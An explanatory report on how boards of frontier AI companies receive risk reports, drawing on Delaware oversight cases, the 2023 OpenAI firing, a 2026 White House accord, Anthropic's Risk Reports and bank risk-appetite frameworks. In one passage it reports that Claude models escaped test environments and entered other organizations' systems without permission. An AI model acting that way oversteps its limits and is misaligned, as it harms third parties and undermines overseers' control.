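# Standardized Risk Reports and Leading Indicators for the Boards of AI Companies

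## Why directors depend on written risk reports

A board risk report is a regular written report on risk that a company's management sends to its directors in a fixed format. Banks and airlines have long used such reports, but companies that build frontier models (AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time) are newer to the practice. Directors of these companies oversee risks they cannot inspect themselves, because few could judge a model's safety by examining it and most are never allowed to do so for security reasons.

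### Boards, committees and management

A board of directors is a small group that oversees a company's management. Shareholders usually elect it, though at some AI companies a nonprofit or a trust picks some or all of the directors. The board hires the chief executive, sets that person's pay and can fire them. It has few other compulsory duties. Allen (1996) noted in *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation* that the board must approve mergers, changes in capital structure and fundamental changes in the business. The modern duty of oversight is named after this Delaware ruling. Officers and employees make nearly all the other decisions, and Allen pointed out that some of those can wreck the company too.

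Boards divide their work among committees of a few directors each, such as an audit committee that oversees the accounts. A committee is independent when its members hold no management job and have no financial tie to the company strong enough to bias their judgment. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt the release of a model, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, but the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release. It is less clear who decides at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law and AI program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer such questions to the board.

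Most directors have other jobs. They meet several times a year, read papers that management wrote, and hear presentations from people management chose. They can ask questions, but it is hard to ask about a problem nobody has mentioned.

### What the directors of an AI company cannot see

A training run is the process, often months long, that produces or improves a model. It ties up a great deal of computing hardware and money, so a company has strong reasons to finish one it has started. The result is a set of model weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who holds them can run the model.

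A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it can do dangerous things such as break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. Deployment means putting the model to use, whether through a public launch or inside the company. Use inside the company, called internal deployment, often comes first, and outsiders may not know that the model exists.

Companies let few people access model weights because nobody can recall a stolen copy, and a thief can remove the safeguards that the company built around the model. Each additional person with access gives attackers another account to break into or another employee to bribe. Test details are also sensitive because a serious test of weapons knowledge contains some of that knowledge. If test questions leak, they can also end up in the data used to train later models, which makes those models' scores on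 the test nearly meaningless.

Giving directors the model's weights would not help them, because a person cannot read a file of many billions of numbers. Even specialists learn about a model mostly by running tests on it. Directors can use an account of those tests that covers what the testers tried, what they found, and how sure they are. Management has to write that account, and the executives who do so often want the model to ship.

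### Lagging and leading indicators

Much of a risk report consists of indicators, numbers that stand in for something harder to observe. A lagging indicator is a count or rate of harm that has already happened. A leading indicator measures weakening safeguards or rising danger before harm occurs. For a car, the number of crashes in the past five years is a lagging indicator and the depth of tread on the tires is a leading one. A car with bald tires is dangerous to drive in the rain even if it has never crashed.

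Leading indicators are uncertain. Many worn tires never cause a crash, so someone can always argue that a bad reading is nothing to worry about. Lagging indicators are harder to dispute, but they arrive late, and for rare disasters they can stay at zero until the disaster happens. The 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery made this problem a central concern in industrial safety.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) summarized a shareholder complaint about Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker. The complaint described five positive tests for the bacterium listeria in 2013 and ten more in 2014. Management had these leading indicators before the lagging ones came in 2015, when customers fell ill and three people died. According to the complaint, the board heard nothing about listeria until February 2015, two days after the company had begun a recall.

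### The duty of oversight

Blue Bell became a leading case on what directors must do to keep themselves informed under Delaware law. A large share of big American companies incorporate in Delaware, including Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm. Shareholders who think directors failed to oversee a company can sue on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit. Before any trial, a judge treats the complaint's specific allegations as true and decides whether it is strong enough to proceed. The Blue Bell and Boeing opinions both come from this early stage, so the facts in them are shareholders' allegations, based partly on the companies' own minutes and emails, that no court had tested.

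The duty goes back to a lawsuit over Caremark, a health care company that faced indictments over its payments to doctors. Shareholders argued that the directors should have known. A 1963 Delaware decision had held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not operate "a corporate system of espionage", but Allen read that decision narrowly. He wrote that directors must attempt in good faith to assure themselves that an adequate information and reporting system exists. That system should bring them the information they need in time, as part of ordinary operations. He left the level of detail to the board's business judgment and did not expect directors to know every part of the operation. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show the lack of good faith that liability requires. Allen called the claims against Caremark's directors "extremely weak" and approved a modest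 settlement.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), and its wording is the test that courts now use. A shareholder has to show one of two things:

- the directors completely failed to set up any reporting system or controls; or
- they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it, so that they never learned of problems needing their attention.

Either way the shareholder must show bad faith, which means that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough.

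Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, wrote the opinion that let the Blue Bell suit go ahead. The company's board allegedly had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety at its meetings, and did not require management to send it food safety reports. The news that did reach the directors was good. In April 2014 they heard of "a good report" from the state environmental regulator, and in September they heard that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. The minutes do not mention the positive listeria tests from the same months.

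The directors answered that Blue Bell had followed federal and state food rules, had safety manuals and commissioned audits, and that management regularly briefed them on operations. Strine rejected this defense, reasoning that following the rules showed at most that management was meeting standard requirements. Management at any company discusses some operational matter at every board meeting, so if such briefings satisfied the directors' duty, it would require nothing of them. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sells ice cream, and because the board had no system for monitoring it, the court inferred that the directors had made no good-faith effort to create one.

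**Boeing.** Two crashes of the 737 MAX airliner, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed everyone on board. In both, software called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Ruling on the shareholders' suit, *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Judge Zurn (2021) found the allegations "remarkably similar" to those against Blue Bell. Boeing's board had five standing committees, and none had airplane safety in its charter. The audit committee handled risk, but mostly financial risk. Employees could take safety concerns to an internal Safety Review Board, which had no channel to the directors. In the summer of 2018 a senior manager at the 737 plant wrote to the head of the program that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane," but no complaint of this kind reached the board.

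The directors had little information after the first crash. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to them about it a week later, in a half-page email in which he called the fleet safe and did not mention MCAS. Around the same time, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the existing fleet would average a fatal crash every two to three years if the software was not corrected. Boeing reached the same conclusion in its own assessment, but management did not brief the board on it. The board's first call about the crash, on November 23, was optional. The directors did not hear a presentation from the executives in charge of engineering and safety at the airliner division until April 2019, after the second crash.

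Zurn stressed that Muilenburg had sent his updates at his own discretion. The board had not asked for them and had no standing requirement for what they should contain, so it had little basis for noticing what was missing. She inferred that the board had failed to set up a reporting system and had ignored the first crash as a warning. She thought the directors' own emails were enough to establish bad faith at that stage of the case. After the second crash, one director proposed devoting a whole meeting to quality and recalled that every board meeting at another company where he had served opened with product safety. Zurn took this as evidence that the directors knew what they should have been doing. The case later settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra.

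### How little the test requires

These opinions require much less than good risk reporting, though they are sometimes read as demanding it. Strine wrote that his court was not examining the effectiveness of a compliance system after the fact. He cited, with no sign of disapproval, the earlier dismissal of a suit against General Motors. The company had a system for reporting risk to the board, and the shareholders thought it should have had a better one.

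Boeing's new reporting system protected its directors in court, but it did not prevent a door plug from blowing out of one of its jets at 15,000 feet in January 2024. Shareholders sued again. By the time of the incident, the company had an Aerospace Safety Committee, which met within a day, met twice more the following week and arranged a factory inspection, according to Compliance Podcast Network's *Boeing, Caremark, and the Evidence of Good-Faith Oversight*. The court dismissed the case on August 13, 2026. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) notes that Zurn was again the judge. As Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) reads the ruling, reports of serious, recurring risks do not by themselves establish bad faith; a red flag must clearly signal that the company is breaking the law or heading for damage, and the directors must consciously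 ignore it.

The Blue Bell suit was the first of its kind to go to trial. According to Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026), the former chief executive testified that the company's leaders had regularly reviewed food safety and sanitation inspection reports. That testimony is hard to reconcile with the complaint. The trial ended in late March 2026. A few days later, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) rated a win for the directors highly probable, but noted that their testimony about the reporting system had surprised the court.

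How any of this applies to AI is unsettled. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Model safety seems mission critical for an AI company in the way food safety is for an ice cream company, and Morrison & Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!* advises boards that the same expectations carry over. But the ice cream and airliner opinions both relied on the detailed safety regulation of those products, and much of what could go wrong with a frontier model would break no specific rule until the harm occurred. A lawsuit filed in California in November 2026 is on firmer ground because it concerns matters of existing law. It accuses Alphabet's directors of ignoring red flags about copyright and biometric privacy, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused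 Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*.

### OpenAI in November 2023

In the best-known failure of trust between an AI company's board and its management, the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired chief executive Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" in his communications with the directors. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and four days later Altman was on his way back. Most of the directors who had removed him left.

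At the time, the board gave no examples. In May 2024, Helen Toner, one of the departed directors, said on the podcast The TED AI Show that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that on several occasions he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, responded by pointing to a review that the law firm WilmerHale had completed in March 2024. The review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the firing. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Stokel-Walker wrote three years later that the precise dynamics remain contested.

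Toner's account and the review's conclusion are compatible, because a board can lose trust in a chief executive over what it was not told without having a particular safety failure in mind. If Toner is right, OpenAI's directors, much like Boeing's, heard what the chief executive chose to tell them and had no standing reporting requirement to check it against. With a required monthly list of planned releases, they would probably have learned of ChatGPT before the launch. If management had left it off, the directors would have had a dated document that omitted it, which is far easier to show to employees and investors than a general complaint about candor.

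## What AI company boards are promised today

In 2023 OpenAI apparently had no standing rule about what management had to tell the board. Its directors would be in a stronger position now. In September 2026 OpenAI and five other American companies promised the White House that an independent committee of each board would receive reports on how well the company controls its models. Anthropic also has its own policy of sending its directors a long written risk assessment at least twice a year, and OpenAI's nonprofit parent has a committee that can halt a release. These promises differ a great deal in how much directors would be told, and when.

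### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for OpenAI. Elon Musk signed for xAI, though later White House statements list SpaceX instead.

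According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
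2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this. It receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from both the internal and external auditors, and it has to ensure that the company fixes what they find.

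The words about hacking were a response to recent events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents.

The fourth layer matters most for directors because it creates the kind of channel that Boeing's board lacked. The committee would hear from the people who run the controls, from colleagues who check them, and from an outsider, so an executive who wanted to keep something from the board would need all three to leave it out.

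The accord is much weaker on how to carry this out. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments. Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing." Mascellino's account of the text mentions no format, minimum contents or schedule for the reports. On that reading, a half-page email like the one Boeing's chief executive sent after the first crash would count as a report.

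The signatories were pleased with the joint commitment. Zuckerberg called it a start, and Huang said developers were "moving together as one." Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks.

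Pascal is right that no outsider can penalize a company for ignoring the accord. It may still matter in a Delaware oversight suit, though no court has tested this. Directors who publicly promised to set up a reporting committee and then never convened it could hardly claim they didn't know what was expected of them, which would make bad faith easier to prove.

### The first deadlines

The September text gave no dates. The companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. The White House published them on December 3, and Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, set them out:

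| Deadline | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to convene a committee of independent directors that checks whether the company is complying |

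Only the board's item uses the words "aim to." As Stan points out, the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The standards and the committee meeting also share a deadline, so a committee that meets on time might review compliance with rules that are a few days old, with an auditor who started a month earlier. At that first meeting, the directors will probably hear mostly from management. The second and third meetings will matter more, but the companies have set no dates for them.

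### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is far more specific. It is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2.

Under this policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation on a fixed coverage date, at most 30 days before publication. It covers all publicly available models. It covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in an earlier report, although any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research counts automatically. If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than any it has publicly analyzed, it must publish an analysis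 of that model's risks without waiting for the next report. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

In a report, the company has to name the threats it considered, give the test results and other evidence for each model, and describe the safeguards in place and how well they work. It then assesses the risk that remains after those safeguards, first for each threat and then overall. It also says whether it believes it has crossed any of the policy's capability thresholds and why the benefits justify the risk.

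A director might do best to start with the retrospective part. There the company must discuss notable lapses or changes in its safeguards since the last report, its decisions since then to deploy new models internally, and any safety goals it missed.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long, including a summary of findings of about four pages. It makes its case on misalignment, the danger that a model itself acts harmfully, in eight numbered claims. It also includes Claude's review of the argument and a section on the report's own limitations. Two of the models it covers were unreleased and had no public names.

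Anthropic's risk report disclosed that for 11 months the company had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without the filters meant to catch bioweapons content (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*), and the company downgraded its own verdict from February. It also raised another risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent security incidents (SC Media, 2026, *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*). The blogger thezvi had been skeptical of these reports but came to support them because the company was disclosing alarming things that it had no obligation to disclose (*Anthropic Risk Report*).

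The retrospective review worked here, but slowly. Directors who relied on the February report saw a more favorable verdict than the company later thought correct. A monthly count of conversations that ran without filters would probably have revealed the gap much sooner.

### Who approves them, and when the board must act

Anthropic's directors receive a Risk Report after management has made its decision. The company's experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. It then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans to develop or deploy models that follow from it. They then promptly share the report, their decisions and the internal feedback with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an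 outside body that appoints a majority of the directors. Including the feedback is a good idea because it lets directors see objections that may have been softened in the final text.

The board and the Trust must both approve the report themselves if a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is an argument that the company's models add relatively little danger beyond what competitors' models already pose. If the company also judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must use the report to compare its models and safeguards with those of its rivals and to describe what it has done to warn the public and push for regulation.

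Involving the directors here makes sense, since a company in a race can use this argument to justify almost anything. But the people who write and approve the report also decide how much it relies on the argument, so a management team that wanted to avoid a vote could base its case on something else.

The policy gives the board several other jobs:

- It approves changes to the policy, in consultation with the Trust. There were five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and two of them reworded the threshold for automated AI research. Directors who compare one report with the next need to know when the yardstick has moved.
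- Every quarter it gets an update on staff reports of possible breaches of the policy, including those that turned out to be unfounded. The company must tell it promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.
- If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must be among the people who receive it.

Since April 2026 the policy has required regular briefings for the Trust on model training, capability evaluations, safeguards and risk analyses. It does not require them for the board, though the directors may well get such briefings anyway.

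In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February rewrite that introduced Risk Reports, Williams and Freund suggested giving the board more power by requiring its approval before the company deploys any model above a certain level of capability. They thought this simple change would add relatively little burden. The rewrite also dropped language implying that Anthropic would pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund disliked that at first but came to view it more favorably, partly because the reports explain the company's decisions on internal models. They still thought that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework."

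### Outside review of Anthropic's reports

An outside review can help directors judge whether to believe a Risk Report, but the policy requires one only if two conditions are both met. First, the report must cover a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would consider that threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress ran at double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation, and looked likely to speed up further. Second, the public version must leave out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The board, the Trust, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can each make that second finding alone.

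The Trust can also request a public or private review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers. It had not requested a review for the August report, though thezvi would have requested one.

Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so directors first read it without the reviewers' comments. Anthropic says it will try to work toward having the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

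METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed parts of both 2026 reports, and its findings suggest that directors would benefit from the wait. The February report argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the risk had been low in mid-July but called it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A board would want to know about that disagreement even if it sided with management.

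How much the public learns from such reviews depends on Anthropic. It could have vetoed or redacted *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but did neither. However, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

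One difference between the public and private versions is now known. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but also described a true figure above two as plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's own leading indicators. A director who saw only the public sentence would have been more confident than the analysts that the speedup was below two. Under the policy, the board receives "the underlying Risk Report," so Anthropic's directors presumably read the private wording.

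### Seats and votes at Anthropic

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and its prospectus describes who chooses these directors. Stokel-Walker reported that the Trust, designed for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders keep 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three. The law professor Kevin Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the trustees, the first of whom the founders helped select.

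Frazier found the prospectus unclear about who decides on a model release. The scaling policy gives that decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, except where the case for release relies on marginal risk. This arrangement may not last, because the board can amend the policy whenever management proposes a change. The Trust is entitled to the regular briefings, but its strongest power is to replace directors, which is a slow and drastic way to object to a release.

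The public hears little from the Trust itself. One exception is the trustees' commentary at the end of Anthropic's annual Public Benefit Report (2026).

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee has a stronger formal power than any that Anthropic's policy gives its board. It sits within the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of the commercial company and can appoint and remove all of its directors. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that gives the committee explicit authority to require changes to safety procedures. The committee can even halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds, so it can reject the thresholds as well as the way management applied them. Because OpenAI made this commitment to a public official, it presumably can't revise the terms alone, whereas Anthropic can revise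 its scaling policy on its own.

The ordinary process, however, does not involve the committee. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive decides whether to release it. An approved release goes ahead unless the committee intervenes, which it can do only if it learns about the model early enough and in enough detail to object. Stokel-Walker's account of the memorandum describes the power to intervene but mentions no deadline for management to report a planned release.

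Zico Kolter chairs the committee and serves only on the foundation's board. Many of the foundation's other directors also sit on the commercial board, which worries Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA. She told Stokel-Walker that for people in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She also said it is very hard to know how well a company is governed when the law requires it to publish so little.

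Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. He is also a non-voting observer on the commercial board, which should let him hear much of what its directors hear. Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, but warns that these numbers don't come from a precise model. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

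A member with his background can question a test result as few directors could, so the committee depends less on management's interpretation. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results." Outsiders can judge little about the committee by that standard so far, because the reports it receives are private.

### Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX

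The accord binds the other four signatories to the same committee and deadlines. It is their clearest public promise about what directors will hear on frontier models. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia are listed companies, so each must also describe its board's role in overseeing risk in its annual proxy statement to shareholders. These descriptions usually name the responsible committee but include little about the papers it receives.

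The promise would change more at some of these companies than at others. Zuckerberg both runs Meta and chairs its board, so a committee independent of management would let the auditors report to directors without going through him. For xAI, the first deadline may be the hardest to meet. thezvi recalled Musk saying some months earlier that the company had no safety department because everyone was responsible for safety. If that was accurate, xAI has until December 31 to create the team whose reports the board committee is supposed to read.

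Google and Meta, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, have at least let an outside organization, METR, assess the danger from AI agents that they use internally. METR did this in the pilot exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This is close to what the accord's third layer calls for, and directors of the four companies could ask to see whatever METR told management.

### The promises side by side

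The first row applies to all six companies, and the others list what Anthropic and OpenAI have promised on top of it.

| Company | Who reports | To whom | How often | On what | What is not public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX (xAI), Anthropic, OpenAI | Teams running the controls; internal and external auditors | Independent board committee | First meeting "aimed" for by January 31, 2027; no dates after that | Whether the controls work and the company fixes problems | Whether outsiders will ever see the reports |
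| Anthropic: Risk Reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Every 3 to 6 months, after management's decision | Threats, test results, safeguards, remaining risk, lapses since the last report | Redacted passages; the internal feedback |
| Anthropic: briefings | The company | Long-Term Benefit Trust | "Regularly" | Training, capability evaluations, safeguards, risk analyses | The briefings |
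| Anthropic: possible breaches of policy | The company | Board | Quarterly; promptly if confirmed and material to safety | Staff reports, founded or not | The updates |
| OpenAI | Management, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee | Unclear | Safety procedures and model releases | The reports; how much notice the committee gets of a release |

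## Stating how much risk the company accepts

A director could receive every report that AI companies have promised and still not know how much risk is too much. When Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, the change could guide its board only if the directors already had some idea of how much risk was acceptable. Banks set these limits in advance in a risk appetite statement, a board-approved document that states the kinds and amounts of risk the company will accept. AI companies can use most of the same method, but the numbers are much harder to get.

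### How a bank sets its limits

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, wrote guidance on these statements after the 2008 crisis. Its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) distinguishes four terms that are easy to confuse. A hypothetical bank shows how they relate. It has $12 billion of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, and its regulator requires it to keep at least $8 billion.

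- Risk capacity is the most risk the bank can take with its present resources before it breaks a constraint, such as a capital rule or its obligations to depositors. This bank can lose $4 billion.
- Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk the bank is willing to take within that capacity. The board decides that a severe recession should cost the bank no more than $2.4 billion.
- Risk limits divide the appetite among business lines and types of risk.
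- The risk profile is an estimate of how much risk the bank is running on a given date, both before and after protections such as collateral.

At the end of a quarter, the bank's directors might see this table:

| Business line or risk | Limit on losses in a severe recession ($ million) | Current estimate ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Home loans | 900 | 700 |
| Business loans | 1,000 | 1,050 |
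| Trading | 300 | 150 |
| Fraud, system failures and lawsuits | 200 | 150 |
| Whole bank | 2,400 | 2,050 |

The bank as a whole is $350 million below its appetite, but business lending is $50 million over its limit. Management could sell some loans or slow new lending. It could also ask to move some of the unused allowance from home loans, which the FSB permits as long as the total stays within the appetite and the right people approve. It can't just wait for the excess to shrink by next quarter.

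Adding up the column assumes that all four losses happen in the same recession. That is sensible for loans, since people who lose their jobs stop paying their mortgages at about the same time that businesses lose customers. The FSB tells banks to consider such connections when they set limits, and to test which events could cause them to exceed their risk appetite. It also wants the statement to include the main assumptions behind the business plan, so that a director can notice when one is no longer true.

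Some risks don't fit in a table of losses. For money laundering, the board might write that the bank will not accept a customer whose real owners it cannot identify. The FSB asks for some boundary or indicator even for these risks, so the bank could count the accounts its staff opened in violation of the rule.

The chief executive, the chief financial officer and the chief risk officer (the executive in charge of measuring and controlling risk) draft the statement, and the board approves it. The three executives then turn it into limits that the heads of the business lines must stay within. The chief risk officer monitors the limits independently of those business lines and promptly tells the board about any serious breach. Internal auditors check that staff are identifying and reporting breaches.

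At some banks, senior management approves the statement and the board only "receives" or "notes" it. The FSB observed that boards tend to understand the statement better when they approve it themselves. It advises bank supervisors to read the minutes for signs that directors rubber-stamped what management gave them.

Getting a risk limit approved at the top of an organization seems easier than applying it lower down. IACPM and PwC's *Risk Appetite Frameworks* (2014) surveyed 78 banks, insurers and development banks. 60% rated their own arrangements highly developed or leading across the whole enterprise, but 60% rated them less than adequate in the lower-level business lines, where people make the daily decisions. The most common difficulty was dividing the risk appetite among the parts of the organization. The measurements behind a limit can also be wrong, as they were before JPMorgan's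 2012 trading loss.

### Whether stronger risk governance makes banks safer

Nobody in this literature has isolated the effect of a company's statement of how much risk it accepts. The best evidence is about the officers and committees who are supposed to enforce the statement.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each company and year, they combined six items into an index. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether that person was an executive officer and among the five best-paid people, and how the pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

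The study compared the index with tail risk, defined as the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. From 1995 to 2010, companies that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had tail risk 5% to 13% lower the next year, depending on the statistical model. Tail risk averaged 4.7% across the sample, so theirs was about 4.1% to 4.4%. Companies with a higher score before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

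These differences are moderate, and their cause is unclear. A cautious bank might give its risk officer more power and also make safer loans, even if the officer has little effect on the lending. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not entirely explain the result, but they acknowledged that separating the two explanations is very difficult. They also found that the banks that did worst in the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not strengthen their controls more than other banks afterwards. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change, even after a crisis.

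A later study had a better way to test causation. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of the board, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer. Some banks already had them and others had to add them. The study, described in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), compared these two groups before and after the change, and banks just above a size threshold with those just below it. Across 120 versions of the analysis, risk fell significantly in 3%, rose significantly in 14%, and showed no significant change in the rest. An earlier version of the work, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), found strong evidence that bank risk fell after the law passed, but the new committees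 and officers did not seem to be the reason.

Both studies could be right, because Ellul and Yerramilli's index largely measures how much power the risk officer has, whereas the law only required banks to appoint one. A bank can meet that requirement by appointing someone nobody listens to. AI companies could likewise set up the board committees they have promised and then ignore them.

### From a tolerance to a required safeguard

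Campos, Papadatos and colleagues adapted this approach to AI in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). Most of them work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI companies' risk management. Their method has three steps.

The company begins by setting a risk tolerance, a level of risk that it commits not to exceed. This serves the same purpose as a bank's risk appetite. The authors prefer to express it as probability times severity over a given period, such as less than a certain chance per year of a certain amount of damage. If severity is too hard to quantify, the company can describe a harmful event in words and attach a probability to it. One of their examples is a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The 10% figure illustrates the format and seems too high for a board to adopt.

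Next, the company picks key risk indicators (KRIs), which are measurements that indicate the level of a risk. The most important KRIs are usually scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. The company sets thresholds for them using a risk model, a step-by-step account of how the AI model could contribute to harm. Experts estimate the probability of each step. For instance, they might identify a hacking task that an AI model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. That task then becomes part of the test. Some KRIs come from outside the company, such as how often criminals use language models.

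Finally, each KRI threshold gets a matching threshold on a key control indicator (KCI), a measure of how well a safeguard works. If a model reaches the KRI threshold, its safeguards must reach the KCI threshold. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a company whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, must protect the model's weights to a specified security level to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

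KCIs can measure how hard it is to steal the weights or how often users get around a deployed model's safeguards. For a model that could cause harm on its own, the paper also calls for positive evidence that it won't. As of early 2025, according to the paper, nobody had demonstrated a method that could give strong guarantees of this kind for large language models.

Choosing any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determines the third. A company with weak safeguards can still stay within its tolerance if its model is less capable. Campos and colleagues think this often happens in practice, because few safeguards exist against the worst risks and companies can mainly adjust the model's capabilities. They recommend that a company pause development if it can't reach the required KCI threshold.

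### A worked example

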